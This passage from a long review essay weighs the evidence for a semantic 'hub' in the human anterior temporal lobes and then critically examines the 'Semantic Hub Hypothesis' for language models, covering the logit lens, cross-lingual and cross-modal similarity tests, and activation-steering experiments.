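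On those three measures, however, the right fusiform gyrus was a stronger predictor, and people with worse tracts on the right had better semantic scores. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a reason to rule out the right side, but a more likely explanation is that 31 of the patients had right-hemisphere strokes, which tend to spare language. The analysis controlled for the size of the damage but not for its side, so the left fusiform result may also partly reflect which side the stroke was on.

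Huang and Cui (2023) propose another site, the left inferior temporal gyrus. It lies next to the fusiform gyrus, and Binney and colleagues had identified the front of both when they compared methods. The fusiform gyrus is long and runs back into the occipital lobe, so a study that treats it as one region can't show whether the important part is in the ATL. Snowden and colleagues cite work on epilepsy in which only stimulation of the middle of the fusiform gyrus stopped people naming things while leaving them able to repeat sentences. If the middle is the crucial part, the hub may extend behind the ATL or lie entirely behind it.

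### Damage that spreads

Some researchers think semantic dementia mainly damages a spoke, the knowledge of what things look like, which the brain stores further back along the underside of the temporal lobe. Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph (2012), in *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia*, tested this with 43 sets of picture-naming scores. At every stage of the disease, patients named familiar and typical things better than unfamiliar and atypical ones. They also did better with things that people know partly through sound and movement, or through touch and handling. Rich knowledge of colour and shape gave no such advantage, and became a growing disadvantage as the disease progressed.

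Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph infer that the hub degrades throughout the illness and that the visual spoke degrades later, once the damage spreads further back in the brain. If the disease had begun in the visual spoke, patients should have had more trouble from the start with things known mainly by sight. The finding supports the theory, but it also means that late-stage patients don't have damage to the hub alone, so evidence from mild cases should carry more weight.

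The problem may reach well beyond the visual spoke. *Anterior temporal lobe degeneration produces widespread network-driven dysfunction* (Guo, Gorno-Tempini and colleagues, 2013) reports scans of healthy people and of patients with semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, a diagnosis that largely overlaps with semantic dementia. In healthy people, activity in the ATL varied with activity in many sensory and association regions. The patients had lost tissue mainly in the ATL, but these connected regions also functioned poorly. Poorer function outside the ATL was associated with lower scores on semantic tasks.

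Guo and colleagues see this as support for the hub, since losing a coordinator should disrupt whatever it coordinates. A defender of the distributed-only view can reply that concepts are lost because all those other regions fail. Snowden and colleagues take a similar position. They point out that the typical microscopic sign of semantic dementia is abnormal nerve-cell branches running through the full depth of the cortex, so the disease may mainly attack connections. They think severe semantic loss appears only when damage that began in the ATL has disrupted pathways across the network, and that there may be no place that represents concepts in general.

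Both sides agree that the trouble starts in the ATL. If damage there is enough to disable regions for sight, sound and action, those regions depend on the ATL, which is a large part of what "hub" means. Electrode recordings by Chen, Shimotake and colleagues showed that patterns on the underside of the ATL reflected similarity of meaning, which makes it less likely that the ATL only relays signals without coding anything about them. Snowden and colleagues suggest testing whether semantic loss becomes evident only when the shrinkage reaches the fusiform gyrus.

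### Left and right

Snowden also compared patients whose damage was worse on the left with patients whose damage was worse on the right. *Graded specialization within and between the anterior temporal lobes* (Rice, Hoffman and Lambon Ralph, 2015) describes the study, in which patients had to recognise famous people from their faces or written names. Patients with more damage on the left did worse than the other group with names and better with faces. One explanation is that the left ATL stores verbal knowledge and the right ATL stores visual knowledge.

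But each group did poorly with both names and faces, and patients who failed to recognise someone's name also tended not to recognise that person's face. Rice and colleagues argue that the differences between the two sides are relative, so they don't require separate systems. This argument is incomplete because semantic dementia always damages both sides to some extent, so two specialised systems would also produce relative differences.

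Surgery on one side is a better test. If the left ATL held all verbal knowledge, removing it should severely impair word comprehension, but surgical patients usually have only mild problems, which show up on demanding tests. In one rare case, surgeons removed one ATL and later the other, and severe semantic impairment appeared only after the second operation. This evidence is imperfect because epilepsy may have reorganised the patients' brains before surgery, but it favours the view that the two ATLs share most of their functions.

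Rice and colleagues describe a model by Anna Schapiro and colleagues that shows how such sharing could work. It resembles the 2004 network, except that its hub has two halves, with dense connections within each half and sparse connections between them. Damage to one half impaired the network much less than the same amount of damage spread over both. The intact half still had a clear pattern of similarities among concepts, and little of the noise from the damaged half reached it. The difference grew when the network was allowed to recover slightly.

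The model can also explain why damage on the left harms naming more than damage on the right. When the left half has stronger connections to speech, losing it harms naming more, even if damage to either half harms understanding equally. The modellers built in these stronger connections, so the model is not evidence that the brain has them. But it does show that left-sided damage can cause a lasting naming problem even if the left ATL is not a separate store of words.

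Brain imaging in healthy people also suggests that the two ATLs share the work. A pooled analysis that Rice and colleagues discuss found activity in both ATLs across many semantic tasks. The left was relatively more active for naming and written words, but the right was not relatively more active for pictures or social concepts. Differences between parts of the same ATL were more robust than differences between the two sides.

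The balance between the left and right ATLs may depend on experience. Wu and Hoffman (2024), in *Verbal semantic expertise is associated with reduced functional connectivity*, analysed resting brain scans from groups of 86 and 642 people. In both groups, people with larger vocabularies had weaker coupling between the undersides of the left and right ATLs. Greater verbal knowledge might make the left side more specialised, though a correlation can't show which came first.

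### Living things after encephalitis

Herpes encephalitis remains a problem for the theory. It often damages both ATLs, yet many survivors have more trouble with living things than with man-made objects. If one hub serves all concepts, damage to it should affect both categories similarly. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, compared seven survivors with seven patients with semantic dementia, choosing groups with similar scores on word-picture matching.

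| Average score | Encephalitis | Semantic dementia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-picture matching | 90% | 86% |
| Naming animals | 72% | 48% |
| Naming man-made objects | 93% | 44% |
| Specific names for animals | 28% | 26% |
| Specific names for man-made objects | 34% | 27% |

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers suggest that semantic dementia and encephalitis disrupt the same hub in different ways. They trained a version of the 2004 network on 30 living and 30 man-made things. They again deleted connections to imitate semantic dementia. To imitate encephalitis, they kept every connection but changed its weight by a random amount, up to 1.45 in either direction. The original weights typically varied by about 0.9 around their average. Only the random changes made the network worse at naming animals than man-made objects.

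Random changes distort signals without weakening them, so the input for a fox still drives the hub strongly, but towards a slightly wrong pattern. Animals have similar patterns, so a small error is enough to produce the name "dog". The patterns for man-made objects differ more, so the same error usually leaves the pattern for a hammer closer to "hammer" than to any other name.

Deleting connections also weakens signals. The similarity among animals helps here, because together they form a broad region that attracts even a weak signal. The network may settle on the wrong animal, but it gets close. A weak signal for a hammer may not reach the region for any object, so the network gives no name. The network therefore makes about as many errors with animals as with man-made objects, but for different reasons.

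The researchers admit that they chose random changes because they expected them to reproduce the pattern in encephalitis, so they tested three further predictions against the patients. The first was that people with encephalitis would name more things than people with semantic dementia who had the same level of understanding. The second was that more of the encephalitis patients' errors would be names of similar things and fewer would be failures to answer. Both predictions were correct. The third was that the gap between animals and man-made objects would shrink when the task asked for specific names, because makes of car are as alike as breeds of dog.

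The gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers conclude that these patients don't have a category-specific impairment. That conclusion is too strong, because five of the seven still gave fewer specific names for animals, and with only 14 items of each kind, a small remaining gap would be hard to detect.

It also isn't clear why encephalitis would distort signals while semantic dementia weakens them. One possible reason is that the infection kills the full thickness of the cortex and some of the tissue beneath, whereas semantic dementia thins the cortex. Another is that encephalitis does its damage quickly and survivors then have months or years to relearn, while semantic dementia keeps destroying whatever patients might relearn. The 2007 paper only raises the second possibility, but hub theorists later simulated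 it. When a network lost many hub connections at once and then had more training, it relearned man-made objects better than animals, because it had too few connections left to relearn the fine distinctions among animals. Gradual loss produced no such difference.

Another explanation is that the inner side of the temporal lobe, where encephalitis does more damage, may be especially important for telling similar things apart. All of these explanations still assume a single hub, and the comparison of patients can't distinguish between them.

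The contrast between the diseases may also be less sharp than the theory needs, because semantic dementia impairs knowledge of every category but possibly not to the same degree. In earlier studies with proper controls, only one of 30 patients with semantic dementia did worse with living things. But the 32 patients in Snowden and colleagues' study named, on average, 6.9 of 20 animals, fruits and vegetables and 9.7 of 20 clothes and household objects. The clothes and household objects were more familiar, which could explain the difference. Henderson and colleagues, however, found a deficit for animate things that the items' psycholinguistic properties did not explain. The deficit was greater in patients with more shrinkage in the anterior fusiform gyri and the right temporal lobe.

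### The angular gyrus

Older accounts of language put concepts in the angular gyrus, a part of the parietal lobe with connections to several senses. In some recent theories, the ATL codes what kind of thing something is, and the angular gyrus codes which things go together or how meanings combine in phrases. A single hub learned both kinds of relation in Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph's network, but this doesn't establish whether the brain uses one hub or two.

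The imaging evidence on the angular gyrus is hard to interpret because the region's activity also depends on how difficult a task is. It is often more active for real words than for made-up ones, and for concrete words than for abstract ones, as one might expect of a semantic region. But it belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that become less active when people start a demanding task. The harder the task, the more its activity drops, whether or not the task involves meaning. Concrete words are usually easier than abstract words, so the greater activity for them may only reflect a smaller drop. When experimenters changed the instructions to make decisions about concrete words harder, the difference reversed.

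Hub theorists have to be careful with this argument because they reject rest as a baseline for the ATL, and a drop below rest might be misleading for the angular gyrus in the same way. It is better to compare tasks with each other: semantic tasks raise activity in the ATL and other tasks lower it, while both kinds of task lower activity in the angular gyrus.

Semantic dementia provides another reason to doubt that the angular gyrus is the main hub. The disease mostly spares the parietal lobes, so an intact angular gyrus evidently can't preserve concepts without the ATLs. The angular gyrus might still help people think about events or combine words, but tests with single pictures and words would largely miss that contribution.

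### Concepts without a hub

Defenders of the distributed-only view deny that any of these regions needs to be a hub. They argue that each region for perception, action or language contributes to a concept according to how much it matters for that concept. The concept of a hammer would depend heavily on regions for handling, and the concept of a zebra on regions for sight. This easily explains why damage in different places can affect different categories, and it requires no representations beyond those the brain already uses to perceive and act.

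Links among sensory regions don't explain how people generalise, for example why they treat scallops and prawns as similar. Snowden and colleagues cite a proposal that language makes this generalisation possible. A child who hears both called "seafood" can apply what they know about one to the other, so no general hub would be necessary. The proposal is plausible for categories that people learn mostly through words.

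It fits less well with observations of animals. In the nineteenth century, Brown and Schäfer removed both temporal lobes from a monkey and reported that it "no longer clearly understands the meaning of sounds, sights, and other impressions". The monkey could still see and hear, and it had never had language. Removing only one lobe had a milder, temporary effect. The operations were crude by modern standards and caused other changes in behaviour, but they suggest that the temporal lobes combined information from the senses before human language existed.

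The computational evidence doesn't rule out the distributed-only view either. Jackson and colleagues' network with direct links was weakest at forming a single representation across contexts, and some critics would say the brain has no such representation. The hardest case for the distributed-only view is mild semantic dementia, in which fairly local damage affects words, pictures and objects together. Defenders of the view have to attribute this to dysfunction in connected regions and explain why so many of those regions stop working properly when the ATLs fail.

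### The graded hub

In the 2004 network, every hub unit had the same kinds of connections, so no part of the hub had a special role. In the ATL, responses vary by region. The upper part responds more strongly to words than to pictures and to abstract words than to concrete ones. The inner part of the underside responds more strongly to pictures and concrete words, and the tip to social concepts. The area between, on the lower outer side (the ventrolateral ATL), responds about equally to all of them.

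Hub theorists explain this with an idea from a network that the psychologist David Plaut published in 2002. He gave each hub unit a position and made its connections to nearer spokes stronger. Units near the visual spoke took part in every task but contributed somewhat more to visual ones. Units in the middle, far from every spoke, contributed equally to all tasks.

For example, suppose the visual spoke is at position 0, the sound spoke is at position 10, and the strength of a connection over distance *d* is 1/(1 + *d*). A hub unit at position 1 has a connection of 1/2 to vision and 1/10 to sound, so vision supplies 83% of the unit's total connection strength. At position 4, vision supplies 58%. At position 5, both connections have a strength of 1/6, so the unit is evenly transmodal because of its position alone.

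In the brain, the theory uses the strength of long-range connections in place of distance. The upper ATL is better connected to hearing and language, the inner underside to vision, and the tip to regions for emotion and social behaviour. The ventrolateral ATL stays transmodal because its connections to these systems are roughly equally strong. This helps with the difficulty in Bajada and colleagues' map of the temporal lobe, where a central position could mean either many strong connections or unremarkable ones. The centre of a graded hub needs balanced connections, but they need not be the strongest.

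Connections seem to shape function outside the ATL as well. Part of the visual cortex responds more to man-made objects than to animals, even in people who have been blind from birth. Hub theorists attribute this to that area's connections with parietal regions involved in handling objects.

The original hub was amodal and uniform, with each unit contributing equally to all concepts. In the revised, graded hub, some units are connected more strongly to one modality than to others, so it is harder to distinguish from Damasio's several convergence zones. In the illustration, if connection strength fell much faster, as 1/(1 + *d*)⁴, vision would supply 99.8% of the total for the unit at position 1, and that unit would in effect belong to a visual zone. One hub and several zones are therefore two ends of a scale, and where the brain falls on it depends on how steep the gradients are.

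The new version of the theory requires the gradients within the ATL to match connections that researchers can measure separately. If it allowed any amount of grading, it could explain almost any result. It rules out sharp borders, a centre that serves only one modality, and a preference for sounds in a region whose connections are mainly visual. The original theory specified very little about differences within the ATL, so the new version is easier to disprove in this respect.

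Its record on such predictions is mixed. Results for words and pictures largely match them. For social concepts, one imaging study found activity mainly in the right ATL, and researchers suggested that this was because the tract to the frontal lobe is stronger on that side. A direct replication found more activity on the left, and later studies disagreed about whether the tract is stronger on the right.

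A 2025 study by Cui and colleagues is a harder test. According to Varma's *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), the study combined three kinds of brain scan in 33 patients with semantic dementia. It found that the left ATL selectively supported abstract verbal knowledge, while the left fusiform gyrus supported both verbal and non-verbal knowledge. *Distinctive Functionality of Semantic Hubs*, which appears to be a preprint of the same study, compares verbal and non-verbal processing within a single sense, so a difference between written words and pictures, for example, can't simply be a difference between hearing and sight.

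Varma takes the result as evidence for several specialised hubs, as in his own model. Its implications for the graded hub depend on where Cui and colleagues drew the boundary of the "ATL". If they measured mainly the upper part or the tip, a preference for abstract words is roughly what the theory predicts, and the fusiform result fits a transmodal centre on the underside. If their ATL region included the ventrolateral centre, the result counts against the theory, because that area should support pictures as much as words. The result also comes from correlations in patients with damage on both sides, so it has the same weaknesses as earlier work on the fusiform gyrus.

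By 2026, researchers on most sides accepted that knowledge is spread across many regions, that the ATLs are important, and that different parts of the ATLs behave differently. Silveri calls the hub account one of the most influential models of semantic memory. Researchers have also become more precise about where the hub is. In *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub*, Muraki, Pexman and Binney (2025) place the primary hub in the ventral ATL, the underside of the lobe, rather than the whole ATL.

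Researchers agree less about whether there is one hub. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia*, a review from May 2026, still treats the choice between one hub across both ATLs and separate verbal and non-verbal systems as a fundamental issue. It notes that imaging and magnetic stimulation in healthy people favour a shared hub, and that later imaging led to the graded version. Gainotti (2026), in *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders*, still stresses that the left and right ATLs play different roles in recognising people. The evidence now fits a graded hub centred on the underside of both ATLs better than the uniform hub of 2004, but the distributed-only view remains possible if lost connections can explain mild semantic dementia.

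## What is the evidence for a semantic hub in language models?

Researchers can record from only a few patches of a living person's brain, but they can read and change any hidden state in a language model. Wu and colleagues used this access in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, which they posted in November 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

"The Semantic Hub Hypothesis", by Wu and colleagues, takes the idea of a hub from a 2007 paper by Patterson and colleagues, which it summarises as the view that "semantic knowledge in the human brain is organized through a transmodal semantic 'hub'", where the contributions of the spokes are combined. All its experiments are on models, so the results have to be judged without relying on the evidence about brains.

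Wu and colleagues call any kind of input, such as Chinese, Python code, images or sounds, a "data type". They propose that a model's early layers map every data type into one shared space, its middle layers compute there, and its last layers turn the result back into Chinese or Python. Alternatively, a model could keep each data type in a separate region of its representation space.

### Two tests

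Let *h*(*x*) be the model's hidden state for an input *x*. Suppose *y* has the same meaning as *x* but belongs to another data type, and *u* is an unrelated input of the same type as *y*. The first test is whether

sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) > sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*u*)).

Here "sim" is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors *a* and *b* it is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries and |*a*| is the length of *a*. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

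The second test is for anchoring, the closeness of hidden states to words of the model's dominant training language. Let *d* be a suitable next word in the dominant language, *i* the same word in the language of the input, and emb(*d*) and emb(*i*) the vectors that the model stores for them. The test is whether

sim(*h*(*x*), emb(*d*)) > sim(*h*(*x*), emb(*i*)).

For this comparison Wu and colleagues use the logit lens, which the online writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies softmax(*Oh*), the step that normally follows the last layer, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. Researchers usually normalise the hidden state first, as in the formula in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025).

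Wu and colleagues illustrate the tests with a model that has read the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to". The next word could be "write" or its Chinese equivalent, 写. If hidden states had only three entries, they might be (1, 2, 2) for the Chinese text, (2, 2, 1) for its English translation and (2, −1, 2) for an unrelated English text. Each vector has length 3, so the Chinese text has a cosine similarity of (2 + 4 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.89 with its translation and (2 − 2 + 4)/9 ≈ 0.44 with the unrelated text. The model passes the first test because the similarity with the translation is higher.

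For the second test, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with stored vectors (1, 0, 1) for "write", (0, 1, 0) for 写 and (2, −1, 0) for "banana". Their dot products with the Chinese hidden state are 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.71 for "write", 0.26 for 写 and the rest for "banana". The model passes this test too, because its hidden state for a Chinese text gives the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one.

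### Languages

Wu and colleagues ran the first test on 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English text; Baichuan-2, whose dominant language is Chinese; and BLOOM, whose training languages were more evenly balanced. They added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of every sentence because the models otherwise tended to switch back to their dominant language after a full sentence. They then took the hidden state at the last token.

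In all four models, translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. The added words give every sentence in a language the same ending, which makes the raw similarities hard to interpret. But the unrelated sentences have these endings too, so the endings can't explain why translations are more similar.

For the second test, they gave 1,000 openings of Chinese Wikipedia texts to Llama-3 and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the actual next token and its English translation at each layer. In the early layers, the logit lens detected neither word better than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, near the end of the model, the English word was much more probable than the Chinese one.

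This experiment covers a narrow set of words because each token had to be a complete Chinese word with a suitable dictionary translation. In the Chinese for "Today is a happy day", only the token for "today" qualified.

The Chinese result also lacks a useful control. Wu and colleagues compare the English word's probability with a baseline in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A common English word might exceed that baseline in any context, whether or not it was the right translation. In another experiment, where Llama-3 gave the word "agent" a high probability almost regardless of the sentence, they corrected for this by subtracting the word's average probability. The same correction would have made the Chinese result more convincing.

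They also estimated how much each layer favoured each language, using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. The score for language *z* is the sum, over all tokens *w*, of the token's logit-lens probability times *p*(*z*|*w*), the probability that *w* comes from *z*. With Chinese input, English dominated the middle layers of the Llama models and Chinese took over only near the end. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern with English input. This is good evidence that the language of the middle layers depends on the training data and isn't always English. Versions with 70 billion parameters behaved much like the smaller ones.

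BLOOM had no dominant language in its middle layers. The tokens closest to its hidden states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but translations still had similar hidden states. A model can therefore have similar hidden states for translations without anchoring them to a dominant language, so the two claims need separate evidence.

### Numbers, code and sentence structure

Arithmetic allows an exact definition of shared meaning, because "5+3" and "two plus six" have the same value but no symbols in common. Wu and colleagues compared expressions in numerals with expressions in English words. Exact translations such as "5+3" and "five plus three" had the most similar representations, as expected, because a numeral and its name have similar stored vectors before the model does any computing. Pairs with different wording but the same value were less similar, but more similar than pairs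 with different values.

The evidence for anchoring is weaker for arithmetic. When a model had to supply the missing number in an expression like "8=5+", the numeral and the English word had about the same probability until around layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. The second test requires English words to be clearly more probable than numerals, but here they were only easy to detect.

For code, Wu and colleagues used 974 short Python programs. Python separates the items of a list with commas, where English would often use "and". Across 6,923 such commas, Llama-2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next. They also gave "and" a higher probability than "or" or "not", so the effect wasn't a general increase in the probability of common English words. In a second experiment with 540 function arguments, the early and middle layers were closer to the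 name that describes an argument's role, such as "start", and the last layers were closer to the expression the program used, such as "0".

Wu and colleagues also report a negative result for code on the first test, but only in a footnote. Their introduction gives code and its description as an example of shared meaning, yet they found that the correspondence between a function and a plain-English specification was often too abstract and inexact to produce similar hidden states. The evidence for code therefore comes from individual tokens. It shows that English words are detectable while a model reads Python, but not that the hidden states for a whole program are close to those for a description with the same meaning.

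The most carefully controlled comparison uses English sentences and a logical notation for them. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation specifies that Eleanor is the seller and Evelyn the recipient. A sentence and its notation could have similar hidden states just because they contain the same names. Wu and colleagues therefore swapped the two names in the notation for 2,233 such sentences, so that in this example Evelyn sold the cake to Eleanor. The correct notation was still closer to the sentence than the swapped one, even when they also shuffled the order of the statements in the notation. BLOOM was an exception, doing little better than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more likely to represent meaning this way, but one model's weak result isn't enough to establish a trend.

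### Images and sounds

Wu and colleagues tested two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 photographs with captions. In both models, the internal representation of a photograph was closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. Neither model was trained directly to produce this similarity, since both learned by predicting tokens. But LLaVA receives its images through part of CLIP, an earlier system trained to match images with captions, so some of the similarity may arise before the image reaches the language model. Chameleon doesn't use CLIP, which makes its result more informative.

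A caption is only a rough equivalent of an image. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports two images from the same collection of photographs that have a similarity of −0.06, although their captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. A matching caption omits much of what the image shows, which could make the test harder. But the comparison captions usually describe quite different scenes, so recognising the general subject of a photograph would be enough to pass.

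Other experiments used individual patches of images. When LLaVA processed an image of a single colour, a patch's hidden state was closest to the name of that colour, out of all tokens in the vocabulary, for just over 20% of patches at the best layers, which is far above chance. With photographs, LLaVA's hidden state for a patch also tended to be closer to the name of the object in it than to a random object's name. For Chameleon, this held at only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

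The evidence for sound comes from SALMONN, a language model that takes audio as input, tested on 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". In the middle layers, the model's representations of clips were closer to those of their own labels than to those of other labels.

### Changing the hidden states

Wu and colleagues tested whether the similarity between hidden states affects what the models produce, since it could be a by-product of training that later layers don't use. They changed hidden states using English words and observed the output.

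"The Semantic Hub Hypothesis" used activation addition to test whether English words could steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" at layer 17 was subtracted from its hidden state for "Good", and the difference was multiplied by 5 and added at the same layer while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese text. Adding the difference should make the continuation more positive, and subtracting it should make it more negative. English words were about as effective as words in the language of the text, with little loss of fluency.

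In Llama-2, English words sometimes steered Spanish text more effectively than Spanish words did. Spanish continuations had an average sentiment score of 0.144 without steering. Steering towards negative sentiment with Spanish words left the score at 0.143, while English words lowered it to 0.097.

The table summarises the other interventions. The percentages are for the best strength or layer that Wu and colleagues tried.

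| Input | Model | Cases | Intended change | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | 846 | "4=1+3" becomes "4=1+2+1" | over 90% |
| Code | Llama-2 | 159 | "range(end)" becomes "range(0, end)" | 67% |
| Colours | Chameleon | 48 | The model reports a different colour | over 80% |
| Animal sounds | SALMONN | 1,000 | The model changes its answer about whether the animal is a mammal | Probability moved the intended way |

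In the arithmetic experiment, Wu and colleagues obtained vectors for numbers from English prompts such as "Eight equals to five plus". They applied these vectors at the plus sign to lower the next number by one. A trial counted as a success only if the model also added "+1" to keep the sum correct. They take this as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning, but by then "4=1+2" is part of the model's input, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to supply the missing 1. The evidence for a shared representation is that a vector from English prompts changed a numeral.

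The intervention was at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, and the small versions of both models have 32 layers. Intervening so close to the output provides little evidence about a hub in the middle of Llama-2.

For code, Wu and colleagues added the stored vector for "start" minus the one for "end" at the opening bracket of "range(". The model then often wrote a 0 as the first argument. The output contained neither English word, so the vector had evidently influenced the choice between two versions of the function rather than just making the model print "start". The experiment tested only one function and steered the model in only one direction. They couldn't repeat it on Llama-3, which usually writes "range(0, end)" anyway.

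The colour experiment used images with two colours. If an image was red and green, for example, Wu and colleagues replaced the hidden states for the red part with the vector for "blue" minus the vector for "red", then asked Chameleon which colours were in the image. The intervention counted as a success only if the model answered both "blue" and "green", so a general tendency to say "blue" wouldn't have been enough. The researchers tried only red, green, blue and black because Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise other colours. They also tried harder questions, such as which country's flag had the two colours, but the model couldn't answer them even without an intervention.

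This intervention is drastic because the vector made from words stays in place at every later layer. It is almost like writing the word "blue" inside the image, although Wu and colleagues point out differences, such as that the word is repeated at every patch. The result shows that Chameleon's later layers can use a word vector in place of an image vector, but not that a real blue patch produces a similar vector.

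In the animal experiment, Wu and colleagues took the hidden states for an animal sound, added the vector for a new animal's name and subtracted the vector for the original animal's name. They then asked the model whether the animal was a mammal. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal lowered the probability of "yes", and the opposite replacement raised it. The added words didn't include "yes" or "no", so the model also had to connect the new animal with a fact about it. This is probably the best of the cross-modal interventions, though like the others it shows how the model handles an inserted word, and only indirectly how it represents a bark.

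### How close is "closer"?

The first test is easier to pass than the phrase "shared space" suggests. Wu and colleagues chose a relative comparison because absolute similarities are hard to interpret in spaces with thousands of dimensions. But their comparison is always between two inputs of the same data type, so it can't detect a wide separation between data types.

Suppose a model represents a happy sentence as (10, 1), a sad sentence as (10, −1), a happy image as (−10, 1) and a sad image as (−10, −1). The happy image has a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the happy sentence and −1 with the sad one. Since −0.98 is greater than −1, the model passes, even though its images and sentences lie in almost opposite directions. The happy image is also far more similar to the sad image (0.98) than to the happy sentence.

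Real models can have this kind of arrangement. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each kind of input. In UniAR's middle layers, the average for happy images was over ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. The other concepts they tested showed a similar or stronger separation, and the other two models also separated text from images.

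Yet vectors derived from one modality often steered the model's output in the other. For each of eight concepts, Zeng and colleagues made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images that differed only in that concept, such as a happy and a sad version of the same person. For each modality, they averaged the differences between the pairs' hidden states to get a steering vector. They then added the text vectors while the model generated images, and the image vectors while it generated text. Another AI model judged whether the output had changed as intended, and its judgements agreed moderately well with people's.

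In UniAR's middle layers, a vector from the other modality was on average 84% as effective as a native one for images and 74% for text. Results varied considerably by concept. The table shows averages over the three models. A value of 1 means the transferred vector worked as well as the native one.

| Concept | From text to images | From images to text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
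| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Scores above 1 are partly due to weak native vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors from images didn't steer images very well.

The invented example shows how steering can transfer between regions that are far apart. The happy sentence minus the sad sentence is (0, 2), and so is the happy image minus the sad image, because the ±10 that separates sentences from images cancels. In UniAR's middle layers, the two happy-minus-sad vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.47, while two random directions in that space typically have a similarity within 0.03 of zero.

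This weakens the inference from Wu and colleagues' interventions. For languages, they used differences between hidden states instead of stored vectors, because the stored vectors for "Good" and "Bad" might differ in the same way as those for "Bueno" and "Malo" without any shared processing. But hidden states can also have parallel differences while lying in separate regions. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that a model uses the same directions for a concept in two data types, but much weaker evidence that it puts the concept in the same region.

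The difference matters less for languages than for images, and Zeng and colleagues did not measure translations. Wu and colleagues define their hypothesis by relative similarity, so a model can satisfy it even if its modalities are widely separated. "Hub" therefore describes a looser arrangement than many readers might expect.

The semantic hub claim is about what happens inside a single model, as *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. It is therefore different from the claim that separately trained models come to represent the world in the same way. Similarity has been hard to interpret in research on that claim too. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Maria Brbic recalls that her group kept asking what the similarity scores meant.

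### Words as a measuring tool

The logit lens ranks tokens from the model's vocabulary even when a hidden state represents an idea that no token expresses. English words at the top of that ranking could mean that the state resembles English, or only that English words are the closest available labels. The meaningless symbols in BLOOM show how little the lens may reveal when a model has a shared space without a dominant language.

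The lens is also less reliable in early layers, because training prepares only the last hidden state for comparison with the stored token vectors. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded there, not as direct evidence of a cause. Wu and colleagues' failure to detect either word in Llama-3's early layers may therefore be due more to the lens's limitations than to how the model works.

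*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests how much the answer depends on the method by applying three methods to the same hidden states. The first is the ordinary logit lens. The second is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its hidden states better predict the final one. The third uses examples in each language to learn which part of the space that language's hidden states occupy, then estimates which language's part a new hidden state belongs to, without decoding it into words.

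The methods gave systematically different results. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did. In Llama-3.1, a close relative of the Llama-3 that Wu and colleagues used, the lens gave strong weight to English in the later-middle layers, while the third method already gave more weight to the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models through training, and the lens-based and word-free methods seldom identified the same dominant language at any stage.

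None of the methods is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final hidden state, so it may favour the output language. The third method is trained on text in each language, so it is sensitive to traces of the input language. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation. Their results cast doubt on how strongly English dominates the middle layers, but they mostly don't affect the first test, because cosine similarity between translations doesn't depend on the stored token vectors.

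*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) checks some of the lens's results against patching, in which researchers copy hidden states from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability the lens gave to common English words such as "the" or "of" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and then rose to 0.97. Patching gave much the same order of events. This agreement supports a temporary lean towards English, which the paper interprets as a default for English and the Latin alphabet. But such a default concerns the form of the output, and a model could have it whether or not it represents meanings in a shared space.

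### Newer models

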